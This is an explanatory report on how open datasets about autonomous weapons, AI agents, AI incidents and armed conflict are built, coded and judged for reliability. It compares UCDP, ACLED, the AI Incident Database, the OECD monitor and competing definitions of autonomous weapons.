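# Open datasets on autonomous weapons, AI agents and AI incidents: how to build them and judge their reliability

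## What these datasets record and who keeps them

Open datasets on autonomous weapons, AI agents and AI incidents are public lists that researchers, institutes and campaign groups compile, mostly from published material. Diplomats, regulators and scholars use them as evidence. Autonomy here means performing a stated function, such as steering or finding a target, without human input during that function. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a file system, with limited human involvement. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm or near harm. The keepers of older datasets on armed clashes and war deaths faced many of the same problems and have written detailed rules for dealing with them.

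### Systems, products and events

Some of these datasets list existing systems. The dataset behind *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), covers armed and unarmed military systems and gives their field of use and development status. The *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023), compiled by researchers at Royal Holloway, University of London, and the University of Southern Denmark, covers only loitering munitions, which are weapons that fly over an area until they find a target and then crash into it. It lists 24 of them. Campaign groups make even shorter lists. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, from the Dutch peace organization PAX, describes ten weapon systems.

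Most entries in a list of AI agents are products on the market. The AI Agent Index (2025) describes 30 agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Salesforce's Agentforce. Seven subject-matter experts filled in 45 fields for each, using public information and correspondence with developers. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), favors depth over breadth, covering widely used products and leaving out many smaller ones. The 2025 index follows a first one from 2024 and uses substantially revised inclusion criteria.

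Other datasets list events. The AI Incident Database follows aviation's example. Its *Defining an “AI Incident”* credits shared records of accidents and near accidents with part of the 81-fold fall in aviation deaths per passenger mile since 1970. The Responsible AI Collaborative names itself as the database's steward on the site's *Contact and Follow* page. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger list compiled mostly by software. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor starts with Event Registry, a news platform that processes over 150,000 articles a day. Language models then sort the AI-related stories into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could occur.

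The two large conflict datasets also list events. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, records deadly violence by organized groups. Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), a US-based non-profit, records demonstrations as well as violence. The political scientist Clionadh Raleigh founded it in 2005, according to GDELT Cloud's *ACLED*. *ACLED Data Enhances Decision-Making in Risky Environments*, by the reseller Carahsoft, gives ACLED's coverage as 244 countries and territories.

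The questions readers can answer from a list depend on what it records. A list of weapons can show that a system exists without showing how often an army has fired it, just as a car maker's catalogue gives every model and its top speed but not how many miles people drove last year.

A list of harms, by contrast, doesn't show what a technology can do or how people mostly use it. A police log of road accidents doesn't record how fast the cars can go, and it leaves out cars that never crashed. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the records of the AI Incident Database, lists generating deepfake videos as the most common primary purpose of the systems involved. This reflects which harms people report, so it would be a mistake to infer that generating video is the main thing AI can do, or even the main thing people do with it.

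Which harms a dataset lists also depends on where its editors look. Editors of the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including a noticeable cluster from Kosovo. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of manipulated media around an election there prompted him to search local coverage and work backward in time.

### What goes into a record

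A record is one row in a dataset, and the unit of record is the kind of thing each row describes, such as a product, a version of a product, a deployment or an event. The unit determines what a count of records measures. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. A local outlet reports the event, and a regulator later investigates. The guide tells editors that the regulator's notice belongs with the existing incident, so the two documents share one record, whereas a dataset whose unit was the document would count two.

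The inclusion rule is the written test for whether a candidate gets a record. UCDP's event dataset requires at least one direct death at a specific place and date, so it excludes a skirmish that wounds a hundred people but kills nobody. A codebook contains this rule, defines every field, lists its allowed values and explains how to choose between them. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) runs to 52 pages and includes appendices on estimating dates, placing events on a map and turning vague numbers into figures.

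A coder reads the sources and fills in the fields. Coders are usually people, but the OECD uses a language model. The job takes judgment either way, as a sample record in the UCDP documentation for programmers shows. On September 25, 2010, al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen ambushed a bus in Sana'a. The record is based on two news articles, one of which has a headline in which the group says it killed 14. The record's low, best and high estimates are all two deaths, both on the government side, and Yemen's interior ministry is listed as the original source. According to the codebook, UCDP tries to keep unreasonable claims out of even the high estimate, which is presumably why the death counts don't include the figure of 14.

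If a second coder, working alone from the same articles and codebook, would enter the same number, that is evidence that the field is reliable. Intercoder reliability measures how much coders agree across many records, after allowing for chance agreement. A field is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and coders can agree perfectly on a field that is not valid. The UCDP figures cover direct deaths, from combat or from violence against civilians. However well the coders agreed, it would be a mistake to use these figures as a measure of a war's full human toll, which includes deaths from hunger or untreated illness.

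### The main datasets and their size

| Dataset | Keeper | One record is | Where the information comes from | Latest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPRI weapons dataset | Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | A military system, armed or unarmed | One-year mapping study | Edition of November 2017 |
| Loitering munitions catalogue | Royal Holloway; University of Southern Denmark | A loitering munition | Makers' marketing, defense ministries, news, older catalogues, social media | 24 (April 2023) |
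| AI Agent Index | Research team; website hosted at MIT | An AI agent | Public information, developers' replies | 30 (2025 edition) |
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative | An event of alleged harm or near harm | News, court filings, official and company documents | Highest ID 1618 (end of July 2026) |
| OECD monitor | OECD | An incident or hazard in the news | Articles from Event Registry | About 18,935 (November 2026) |
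| UCDP event dataset | Uppsala University | An incident with at least one direct death | News, then specialized sources | 417,968 (covers 1989–2025) |
| ACLED | ACLED, a US non-profit | An event of political violence or a demonstration | Media, civil society, local partners | Over 1.3 million (2022) |

A dataset's size is weak evidence of how much harm there is or how good the dataset is. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has more than eleven times as many entries as the highest ID in the AI Incident Database, but it also counts hazards. One of its entries for November 10, 2026 is a forecast by the head of Germany's employment agency that the country may lose about 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years. Atherton and McGregor's guide for editors of the AI Incident Database excludes forecasts unless the source also documents a concrete event. That database's highest ID only roughly indicates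 how many incidents it contains, because editors retire an ID when two records turn out to describe the same thing.

The ACLED total is well out of date. ACLED's *Conflict Index & 2026 Watchlist* reports more than 550 incidents of conflict and political violence a day in 2025, or about 200,000 over the year. Part of the dataset's growth since its early years comes from covering more countries. For example, ACLED's *Country/time-period coverage* shows that records for Cuba and Barbados begin in January 2018.

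Even within one program, the total depends on whether events, conflicts or deaths are counted. UCDP lists 417,968 individual events, such as ambushes, bombings and massacres, over 37 years. For 2025 alone, Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counts 65 conflicts with a state on at least one side and about 244,600 people killed in organized violence. All of these figures describe the same kind of violence, and someone could reasonably quote any of them to show how much war there is.

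### Capability, fielding, use and autonomous use

Public debate about autonomous systems often confuses four facts, each of which can be true without the next: capability, fielding, use and autonomous use. For example, a car may have a mode that steers for the driver, which is a capability. Offering the car for sale is the equivalent of fielding a weapon, which happens when an armed force takes it into service. Driving the car to work is use, and switching the mode on during the trip is autonomous use, at least of the steering.

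Evidence for the fourth is the hardest to find. Incident 1552 in the AI Incident Database concerns a fatal crash at a Texas home, and the only evidence in its title is that a Tesla driver "reportedly said" the driver-assistance mode was engaged. A car's make and model can establish that it has such a mode, but establishing whether the mode was on at the moment of the crash requires witness accounts or the car's own data.

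Weapons raise the same difficulty, with fewer witnesses. The loitering munitions catalogue draws partly on manufacturers' brochures, and its researchers neither watched the weapons in testing nor used them. They write that the weapons may have latent autonomous features, but "we cannot claim to know whether these capabilities have been fielded". They add that the rules under which armed forces operate the weapons are uncertain. A brochure is evidence that a maker advertises a capability, and wreckage is evidence that somebody used the weapon, but neither shows whether a person or the software picked the target.

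Lists of capabilities can also understate autonomy in practice, as the AI Agent Index shows for business agents. The index grades autonomy from Level 1 to Level 5, with less human involvement at the higher levels. Customers configure business agents at Level 1 or 2, but the agents often run at Level 3 to 5 once deployed, when an event such as an incoming message can set them off with no person involved. A record of the configuration stage alone would make these agents look more closely supervised than they are. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to accept words like "agent" and "agentic" in marketing as evidence of what a system actually did.

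Two September 2026 records in the OECD monitor merge the four facts. One concerns Russia's Gerań-4 and Gerań-5 drones in Ukraine, and the other a Ukrainian Sargan 3000 sea drone that destroyed a Russian unmanned vessel. Both carry the code "High-action autonomy (human-out-of-the-loop)". The stated reasons for listing the Russian drones are that AI plays a role in their navigation and targeting and that their attacks did damage. Those reasons support capability, fielding and use, but they don't show that the drones chose their targets without an operator. The Sargan record describes the encounter as a battle between autonomous drones, but someone on shore may still steer a boat with no crew. A language model writes these codes from up to three news articles per event, and the OECD does not independently verify what the articles say. Counting such records would therefore measure press descriptions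 rather than how often weapons select their own targets.

This is easy to fix by giving each of the four facts its own field, with its own source and date. The last field will often be empty, and readers will be able to see that.

### Who uses the lists, and the order of work

SIPRI launched its report the week a United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems first met in Geneva. The foreign ministries of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland supported the study. At the launch, SIPRI said the study was meant to help diplomats and civil society understand the technology, and to offer concrete examples for deciding where autonomy starts to raise legal and ethical concerns. Negotiators can use such examples to check, before a vote, whether a proposed definition would cover an air defense system that many armies already own.

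Regulators are more interested in harms. The OECD built its monitor to give policymakers an evidence base, and Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, say that governments, companies and civil society groups are all developing ways to monitor AI incidents. Journalists use the same records. In TIME, Booth (2026) used the AI Incident Database to report that incidents in the ten months to October 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. Such comparisons call for caution because the editors' own research partly affects which incidents are added, as Atherton's account of the Kosovo cluster shows.

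Researchers use the conflict data to follow violence over decades. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), a Peace Research Institute Oslo paper, uses UCDP data to cover 1946 to 2025. It gives more than 255,000 fatalities for 2025, about 10,000 more than Uppsala's own figure for organized violence. Gaps like this are a good reason to check which version of the data a total uses and which categories of violence it includes. In the codebook, Högbladh asks users always to state the version.

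A list made for one purpose can mislead when used for another. PAX chose its ten weapons to show how varied such systems are, so the share from any one country means nothing. The AI Agent Index covers 30 prominent products, so its percentages describe only prominent products. UCDP states in its codebook that it prioritizes consistency across countries and years over the fullest possible picture of any single conflict, so its data suit a scholar comparing many wars better than a court examining one.

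The builder of such a dataset first decides what question it should answer, then defines the unit of record and the inclusion rule to fit. The next step is to code the records and test whether independent coders agree. The builder then checks what vendors and armed forces say about their own systems, and marks what they keep secret. Estimating how many cases the sources missed makes sense only after these steps. The order matters because later steps cannot correct mistakes made in earlier ones. For example, careful coding cannot turn a list of press reports into a list of events.

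Maintenance goes on for as long as people use the data. In 2017, with version 17.1, UCDP changed its identification numbers for conflicts and armed groups. The 2026 codebook still warns users that the new numbers do not match the old ones.

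## Choosing the unit and the threshold: practice in conflict datasets

"War" and "conflict" are vague words, and a lot of violence falls somewhere between a bar fight and two armies shelling each other for a year. A dataset needs a rule that different coders can apply to all of it in the same way. The main conflict datasets use quite different rules, and their creators have argued in print about the results.

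### How UCDP defines an armed conflict

UCDP and the Peace Research Institute Oslo jointly publish an annual list of armed conflicts going back to 1946. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) defines a state-based armed conflict as an incompatibility over government or territory in which both sides use armed force, at least one side is the government of a state, and the fighting causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year.

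An incompatibility is a clash between the parties' stated positions. It concerns government if they disagree about the political system or who should rule, and territory if they disagree about, for example, secession or autonomy for a region. Coders record what the parties claim to be fighting over, which may differ from why they fight. If a rebel leader wants a region's diamonds but demands autonomy for it, the coder records the incompatibility as "territory". This makes the field less informative, but coders can fill it in from public statements without guessing at motives.

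Armed force is the use of any material means, including sticks, stones, fire and water, that results in deaths. The government is whoever controls the capital. Its opponent can be another state or an organization that has announced a name for itself, so a spontaneous riot doesn't qualify, however many people die in it.

The 25 deaths must occur between one pair of opponents, which UCDP calls a dyad. If two rebel groups fight the same government over the same issue and each fight kills 20 people, UCDP records no conflict, despite 40 deaths in total. The deaths must also fall within one calendar year. Thirty deaths between November and February may not count as a conflict, because neither year may reach 25. A single attack can reach the threshold, as the 1998 Omagh bombing in Northern Ireland did.

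Each row in the list is one conflict in one year. UCDP codes a conflict as minor if it killed 25 to 999 people that year, and as war if it killed 1,000 or more. It once had an intermediate code for conflicts that killed fewer than 1,000 people that year but more than 1,000 since they began. Many users read the three codes as a simple scale of severity, so UCDP moved the running total into a separate field.

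The threshold has a large effect on the totals. Uppsala University classified 13 of the 65 state-based conflicts in 2025 as wars, so a count of wars alone would leave out the other 52.

### A threshold of 1,000 deaths, and no threshold

The Correlates of War project is an older academic effort whose war lists start in 1816. It sets its threshold for a war at 1,000 battle deaths. Noonan and Teorell (2023) kept that threshold in *The Historical Conflict Dataset (HCD) v1.0*, which merged the project's lists with two others. A high threshold is practical for the nineteenth century because large wars probably left better records than small clashes did.

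ACLED records single events, each at a named location on a specific day. It sets no minimum number of deaths for a battle and leaves it to users to group events into wars or campaigns. But a demonstration needs at least three people, and a strike counts only if it comes with a demonstration. ACLED also merges some events, so its event count is lower than the number of attacks. For example, it records an airstrike during a ground battle as part of that battle.

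Suppose a government fights one named rebel group for control of the country, in a period that all three projects cover. The fighting kills 24 people in the first year, 26 in the second and 1,100 in the third, all of them combatants.

| Dataset | Year 1: 24 deaths | Year 2: 26 deaths | Year 3: 1,100 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCDP annual list | No row | Minor conflict | War |
| UCDP event dataset | Deadly events, flagged as an inactive year | Deadly events, active year | Deadly events, active year |
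| Correlates of War | No war | No war | War |
| ACLED | All reported events, deadly or not | All reported events, deadly or not | All reported events, deadly or not |

UCDP's annual list records no conflict in a year with 24 deaths and a conflict in a year with 26, but it gives 26 and 999 deaths the same code. UCDP's event dataset includes the events of the 24-death year only because the same dyad passed 25 deaths in another year. If the fighting had stopped after those 24 deaths, the published data would contain none of it.

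UCDP can add those earlier events because it keeps information on violence that has not yet qualified. The annual list also gives two start dates, one for the first death and one for the day deaths reached 25 in a year. In the conflict over Eritrea, the first deaths came in September 1961, but UCDP recorded no year with 25 deaths until three years later. Dataset builders should likewise keep rejected candidates and record why they were rejected, because some will qualify later.

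These choices also affect research findings. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl made their own list of civil wars from 1945 to 2016 and reran several studies that had used the UCDP/PRIO list. Several important results about the causes or consequences of civil war depended heavily on how researchers coded it.

### Publishing the uncertainty

News reports of killings are often vague about how many people died, where and when. UCDP publishes much of this uncertainty with its data. Each event, like the Yemen record described earlier, has low, best and high estimates of deaths. Högbladh explains that the best estimate is the sum of deaths on each side, civilian deaths, and deaths of people whose status is unknown. One death in any of the three estimates is enough for a record, so the low estimate can be zero.

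The range from low to high covers the figures that coders found credible in the sources. It isn't a statistical confidence interval, and the true number can lie outside it if the sources missed some of the dead. Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2026) approached this problem in *The underreported death toll of wars* by surveying UCDP's coders.

UCDP also grades how precisely it knows the date and place of each event. The date code runs from 1 for an exact day to 5 for a range of more than a month and up to a year. For place, code 1 means an exact location and code 2 means somewhere within 25 kilometers of a known point. Codes 3 and 4 mean the sources give only a district or a province, code 5 covers lines and vague areas such as a river or a border, and code 6 means only the country is known. Averaging the place codes as if they formed a seven-step scale would be a mistake, because code 7 stands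 for international waters or airspace.

A third code shows whether the source describes a single incident. One example in the codebook is a Ukrainian government statement that 29 people had died in several clashes over six days. Coders can't divide the deaths among the clashes, so they enter one event with the lower clarity code and a date range.

Without such codes, the data would look more exact than they are. Mapping software needs a point for every event, so when UCDP knows only the province, it typically uses the province's center. A map that ignores the place code may show killings in a town where nobody died. When UCDP doesn't know the day a conflict reached 25 deaths, it enters December 31. An analyst who overlooked the precision code could wrongly conclude that conflicts tend to escalate on that day.

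ACLED grades the precision of each event's date and place from 1 to 3. It gives one figure for deaths, choosing the most conservative when reports conflict. It also enters 0 when it has no information on deaths, so a zero doesn't always mean that nobody died. A separate code for "not reported" would remove the ambiguity.

### Disputes over narrow and broad rules

*In Data We Trust?* (Eck, 2012) compared the ACLED and UCDP event datasets for Africa from 1997 to 2010. ACLED had 34,742 violent events and UCDP had 11,418. The gap was widest for violence against civilians, where UCDP had only 17% as many records as ACLED. Much of this gap arose because ACLED accepted events with unidentified attackers, and some because its inclusion criteria were looser. For example, one ACLED record of violence against civilians described rebels in Burundi who stole about 51 cows and shot another 17 cows dead.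 In Algeria, however, UCDP had 2,371 events and ACLED had 798, which is hard to explain by the inclusion rules because UCDP's are narrower.

Eck then checked the coding of one randomly chosen year each for Algeria and Burundi, comparing the entries with the text that coders had saved from their sources. In Algeria in 1997, 52% of ACLED's 116 events had at least one error, compared with 5% of UCDP's 128. In Burundi in 2000, 25% of ACLED's 496 events had at least one error, compared with 2% of UCDP's 188. One ACLED event was recorded about 150 kilometers from its true location because the coder had picked another village with the same name.

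ACLED's most common error was in the precision code. Coders marked locations as exact when the report gave only a nearby town or a region. Across Africa, ACLED coded 77% of its violent events as having an exact location, compared with 29% for UCDP. Eck warned that this error moves rural violence into towns on the map, so a researcher could find a false link between violence and, say, population density.

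Eck works at Uppsala University, where UCDP is based, and checked only two country-years, chosen from the few where ACLED's notes were long enough to allow it. The results are good evidence of a problem with precision codes in those files, but they can't give an error rate for ACLED as a whole, especially not for its current data, which ACLED says goes through a multi-stage internal review before each weekly release. The errors still show that careless precision coding can do harm, because users trust the codes.

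In 2023 ACLED's founder Clionadh Raleigh, with Roudabeh Kishi and Andrew Linke, argued that fixed definitions and death thresholds make datasets miss instability, because violence changes form and many armed groups have no public name or stated aim. Their main example was Mexico in 2021, where ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths and, they wrote, UCDP recorded only 28.

UCDP's director, Öberg, disputed this in *Measurement Sophistry* (2025), writing that the 28 deaths belong to just one of UCDP's categories, deliberate attacks on civilians by an organized group. UCDP's full count for Mexico that year was almost 19,000, more than twice the total implied by the critics' own figures for ACLED. UCDP identified 110 of the dead as civilians and 262 as gang members, and coded the rest as unknown. The critics had also written that UCDP omitted the Pokot militia in Kenya. Öberg found nine conflicts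 involving the Pokot in UCDP's data for 1997 to 2020, with more than twice as many deaths as ACLED recorded.

A later article, *Measurement issues in conflict event data* (Öberg and Yilmaz, 2025), attributes the differences in the disputed cases mostly to secondary coding rules, judgments about sources and misreadings of UCDP's data, and less to thresholds and the choice of sources.

Mexico is therefore poor evidence that a death threshold leaves out violence, though it does illustrate how easily users can misread an "unknown" code. Anyone who adds up only UCDP's civilian column gets 110 deaths, but the true number of civilians killed could be far higher.

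The critics' other examples are stronger. ACLED includes killings of drug suspects in the Philippines and attacks on politicians in Madagascar. Öberg agrees that these fall outside UCDP's scope but denies that this makes UCDP's data less valid, because validity depends on what a dataset is meant to measure. Adding other violence to a measure of civil war would make the measure worse, and data collected under a changing definition can't show a trend. But that argument doesn't help an aid agency in Manila that needs to know where people are being killed, whoever is killing them.

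Broad inclusion rules also require better sources. Öberg points out that deadly events in large wars interest news audiences everywhere, whereas a small local protest may appear only in the local press. In the data Eck examined, ACLED had only 8 non-violent events, such as troop movements, for every 100 violent ones, although armies presumably move more often than they fight. Similarly, an AI incident list whose rule covers all near misses will contain only those that someone made public.

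### A dataset of military capabilities

Correlates of War also has a dataset of what armed forces own, the closest precedent for recording an AI capability. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (April 2026) covers 31 technologies in eight categories, from small arms to ballistic missiles. Jacob Gerner Hariri, a political scientist, and Asger Mose Wingender, an economist, host the data, and Correlates of War's *Data Sets* lists version 1.1 as current. Hariri and Wingender explain the coding in *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (2025), an earlier draft with 29 technologies.

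The unit is one technology in one state in one year. A state counts as using a technology if the technology is part of the armament of its military or another branch of its government. Experimental prototypes and manufacturers' test specimens don't count. The year of adoption is the first year of use, even if the state never fires the weapon in a war.

Each combination of state, technology and year gets a 0 if the state does not use the technology, a 1 if it does, or a 9 if it has adopted a better technology of the same kind. The French army adopted its first effective breech-loading artillery in 1877, so the code for France is 0 through 1876 and 1 from 1877. The code for this older technology became 9 in 1898, when France adopted a field gun that absorbed its own recoil.

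When no source gives the year of adoption, Hariri and Wingender look for the latest year in which the state didn't yet have the technology and the earliest year in which it did. If a report from 1880 shows an army without machine guns and one from 1884 shows it with them, the entries for 1881 to 1883 stay blank. Only 4.5% of the 5,320 pairs of state and technology needed such an interval, and more than half of those intervals were shorter than five years. For the other pairs, the year is known or adoption fell outside the period covered. Some of this completeness rests on assumptions, for example that every state that became independent since 1990 had assault rifles from the start.

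The dataset doesn't record how many weapons a state has, because sources before the twentieth century rarely do. Hariri and Wingender argue that recording only whether a state has a weapon is still informative, since armies tend to standardize their equipment quickly. Russia adopted a new rifle in 1891 and had enough for all its soldiers within five years. This argument is weaker for AI agents, which a company may offer to every employee while only a few use them.

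To compare whole arsenals, Hariri and Wingender add up the technologies. In their notation, the level of state *i* in year *t* is

I_it = Σ_j d_ijt

where d_ijt is 1 if the state uses technology *j* or a more advanced one in the same category, and 0 otherwise. A state with automatic machine guns thus also gets the point for the older hand-cranked type. The sum ranks states correctly if they all adopt technologies in the same order, which Hariri and Wingender call a useful approximation that doesn't always hold.

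A similar score for autonomy would be harder to defend. A drone that finds targets by itself but needs a pilot to land would score one point, and so would a drone that lands by itself but needs a person to find targets. The total wouldn't show which drone finds its own targets, the difference that matters most to a diplomat.

### What carries over to AI

Hariri and Wingender's way of dating adoption suits AI systems well. A record can give the latest date on which sources show a system without a function and the earliest date on which they show it with that function. Their rule on prototypes is equally useful for distinguishing capability from fielding. UCDP's precision codes would work for AI incidents with little change, because news reports are often vague about which version of a product was involved, just as they are about where a skirmish took place.

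The comparison also fails when events are investigated late. Researchers can count deaths long after the fact, and UCDP adds old events when a truth commission or a court uncovers them. But wreckage doesn't show whether software chose the target, and if nobody kept the system's logs, later investigators may never find out.

Autonomy is also a latent property, so it has to be inferred from what a system does or from its documentation. A software update can add target recognition to a thousand drones overnight without changing how they look, and another update can remove it. Hariri and Wingender don't code for states giving up a technology, because this is rare. Their example is Costa Rica, which disbanded its army in 1949 and kept only police small arms. Software commonly loses functions, so a record of an AI capability should name the version and the date of the evidence, and nobody should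 assume that the record still holds a year later.

The draft's list of technologies has a single entry for armed drones, so a drone that a pilot steers onto its target would get the same code as one that picks the target itself. UCDP's threshold of 25 deaths is arbitrary, but deaths can be counted. Autonomy has no such unit, so an inclusion rule for autonomous weapons has to specify which functions qualify a weapon.

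## Deciding which weapons count as autonomous

A landmine explodes without anyone giving an order at that moment. An attack drone may fly most of a mission by itself but still need a pilot to choose the target. Governments, aid organizations and scholars disagree about whether weapons like these are autonomous, so a dataset's total depends heavily on its rule for which weapons to include.

### Three ways to define autonomy

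SIPRI says autonomy can be defined by the human's place in the control loop, the sophistication of the machine's decisions, or the function the machine performs.

Control-loop definitions sort weapons by what the operator does. If a person is "in the loop", the weapon fires only on that person's command. If a person is "on the loop", the weapon can fire by itself while the person watches and can stop it. If people are "out of the loop", nobody can step in. These labels are easy to explain, but many weapons fit more than one. The crew of an air defense battery may be able to switch it from manual to automatic fire, so the label describes a setting rather than a type of weapon. The label can also vary by task, since a drone might need a person's command to fire but not to land.

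Under definitions based on sophistication, a machine is "autonomous" only if it interprets a situation and chooses among several actions. Simpler machines are "automated" or "automatic". Coders would struggle to apply these distinctions consistently. The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quote a 2019 Red Cross report that found "no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems", and they prefer to treat autonomy as a sliding scale. But a coder would have to know how a weapon's software works to place it on that scale. Sophistication is also a poor guide to danger. Landmines, for example, are dangerous partly because their very simple triggers can't tell a soldier from a child.

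A functional definition classifies a machine by the tasks it performs without a human. SIPRI coded its dataset this way, sorting the functions into five areas: mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability (working with other systems) and health management (monitoring the machine's own condition). Coders can then answer several narrow questions instead of one vague one, and look for a separate source for each.

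For the same reason, SIPRI advised diplomats to discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" instead of autonomous weapons as a general category. It also advised them to pay less attention to "full" autonomy and more to how autonomy changes human control.

### SIPRI's dataset and its successors

By April 2017 SIPRI's dataset held 381 systems from 12 countries. These include unarmed military robots and weapons whose only autonomous functions have nothing to do with targeting, so 381 isn't a count of autonomous weapons. SIPRI also called the mapping non-comprehensive, so some systems that existed in 2017 are missing.

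SIPRI looked closely at five classes of weapon. Air defense systems, such as the Phalanx gun and the Patriot missile battery, shoot down aircraft and missiles. Active protection systems, such as the Arena on Russia's T-80 tank, destroy rockets and missiles aimed at their own vehicle. Robotic sentry weapons, such as South Korea's Super aEgis II, guard a fixed place. The other two classes are guided munitions and loitering weapons.

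Most of the weapons that could find and attack targets by themselves were defensive. People supervised them, and the weapons were meant to fire without a command only when an attack came too fast for a human to respond. Loitering weapons were the only offensive type SIPRI knew of that could do this. People still decided in advance how long these weapons would fly, over what area, and what category of target they could attack.

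SIPRI also found that the underlying technology was old and fairly limited. Software for recognizing targets automatically dates from the 1970s, and its performance dropped quickly in bad weather or cluttered surroundings. Machine learning in weapons was still experimental.

These findings describe the situation in 2017, so readers need newer evidence to know whether loitering weapons are still the only offensive type or whether target recognition still fails in the rain.

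The appendices also show why users should check how a builder chose the entries in each part of a dataset. SIPRI listed air defense, active protection, sentry and loitering weapons that could engage targets autonomously. For guided munitions and unmanned combat systems, it gave only samples it called non-representative, so comparing the lengths of these lists would be misleading.

In 2016 the political scientist Heather Roff compiled a dataset that also recorded functions such as homing and navigation separately. A later catalogue, from 2023, covers only loitering munitions, one of SIPRI's five classes. Automated Decision Research, which published *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), has a website with a section on weapons systems and a record of what each state says about regulating them.

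### The American, Red Cross and British definitions

The US Defense Department's 2023 definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It expressly includes weapons that operators can override. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) quotes the department's 2012 definition, which is almost the same but has "human operator" instead of "operator". According to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the 2012 definition was widely used in the international debate.

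The American directive covers more than the weapons it defines as autonomous. The copy annotated by Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, shows that it also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The 2012 version left out mines, even those that fit its definition. A dataset builder who uses the American rule should therefore say whether the list follows the definition or the directive's scope.

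The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) focuses on autonomy in a weapon's critical functions, meaning selecting a target and using force against it. Lundgren and Wood group this with the American definition as the "standard view", which Human Rights Watch and many scholars share. The Pentagon wrote its definition to manage its own weapons programs, whereas the ICRC (2026) uses the idea in an August working paper on what a legally binding instrument should contain.

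Britain's Ministry of Defence once used a much stricter definition. Its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft described autonomous systems as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". In the same document, the ministry stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and didn't intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood argue that the definition seemed designed to make that statement true. In 2022 the ministry replaced the document with a less strict one, in which it still says that Britain has no armed autonomous aircraft and no plans for them.

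Besides its political defect, the 2017 wording is hard to apply as an inclusion rule. A coder can look for evidence that a missile locks onto a radar by itself, but it is much less clear what evidence would show that a missile understands a commander's intent. Two coders could therefore read the same test report and disagree.

Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) propose another strict definition, which requires an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach a goal and that users deploy to exert physical force. Lundgren and Wood object that under this definition a missile-armed drone would stop being an autonomous weapon whenever its owner sent it out only to take pictures. A dataset of weapon types that used this definition would therefore classify the drone correctly for only some of its missions.

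They also object that the definition would settle the legal debate in advance, because a weapon that rewrites its own programming would be illegal to use, since nobody could test it properly. This objection is less convincing because Taddeo and Blanchard treat a weapon's ability to change its own rules as optional. They require only that its internal states change, as those of any computer do.

### The text that the UN expert group adopted

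SIPRI wrote its report for the first meeting of the group of governmental experts that works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. On September 4, 2026, the group adopted by consensus a report that includes a working characterization of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The characterization is in paragraph 25 of CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as the final report.

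As Lundgren and Wood quote it, the paragraph concerns systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The system must do this without intervention by "a human being operating the system", and the engagement must be the kind that "results in loss of life".

The earlier draft, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of December 18, differed in ways that matter to a coder. It described a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" able to identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This main sentence didn't mention death, and a separate point stated that a system still qualified if an army could use it merely to injure people or damage objects. The September text moved loss of life into the description of the capabilities a system must have.

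The December draft was a revision. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* lists the chair's changes, such as replacing "death" with "loss of life" and restoring "identify" next to "select and engage". UNODA's list of documents includes further suggestions from the chair on the wording of paragraph 25, dated August 31, four days before the group adopted it. A dataset that claims to follow "the UN definition" should therefore give the document number and date.

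Before the adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out the understandings behind the paragraph. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he explained that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, so it makes no difference what a system was designed to do or what it mainly does. The group had considered proposals based on design purpose and primary function but had not adopted them.

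Suppose a company builds a gun to shoot down drones, and its software can also detect and fire on people. If the rule depended on what a weapon was designed for, the company could keep the gun off the list by advertising it as a counter-drone weapon. Under the chair's reading, the gun qualifies because it can target people.

With this reading, dataset builders don't have to guess at motives, much as UCDP codes what rebels say they want instead of guessing why they fight. But a weapon's capabilities can be hard to document, because a brochure usually describes what the weapon is for, and there may be no published list of everything else it could do. A coder who finds no evidence of a capability should record that the sources are inconclusive instead of entering "no".

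The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. A system that picks its own targets within a category still counts. For example, three radar trucks that a scout has just photographed are a specific group, while all radars in a valley are a category. The chair's explanation implies that an order to attack the three trucks may fall outside the characterization, but a weapon that could carry out an order to attack any radar in the valley would still have the capability.

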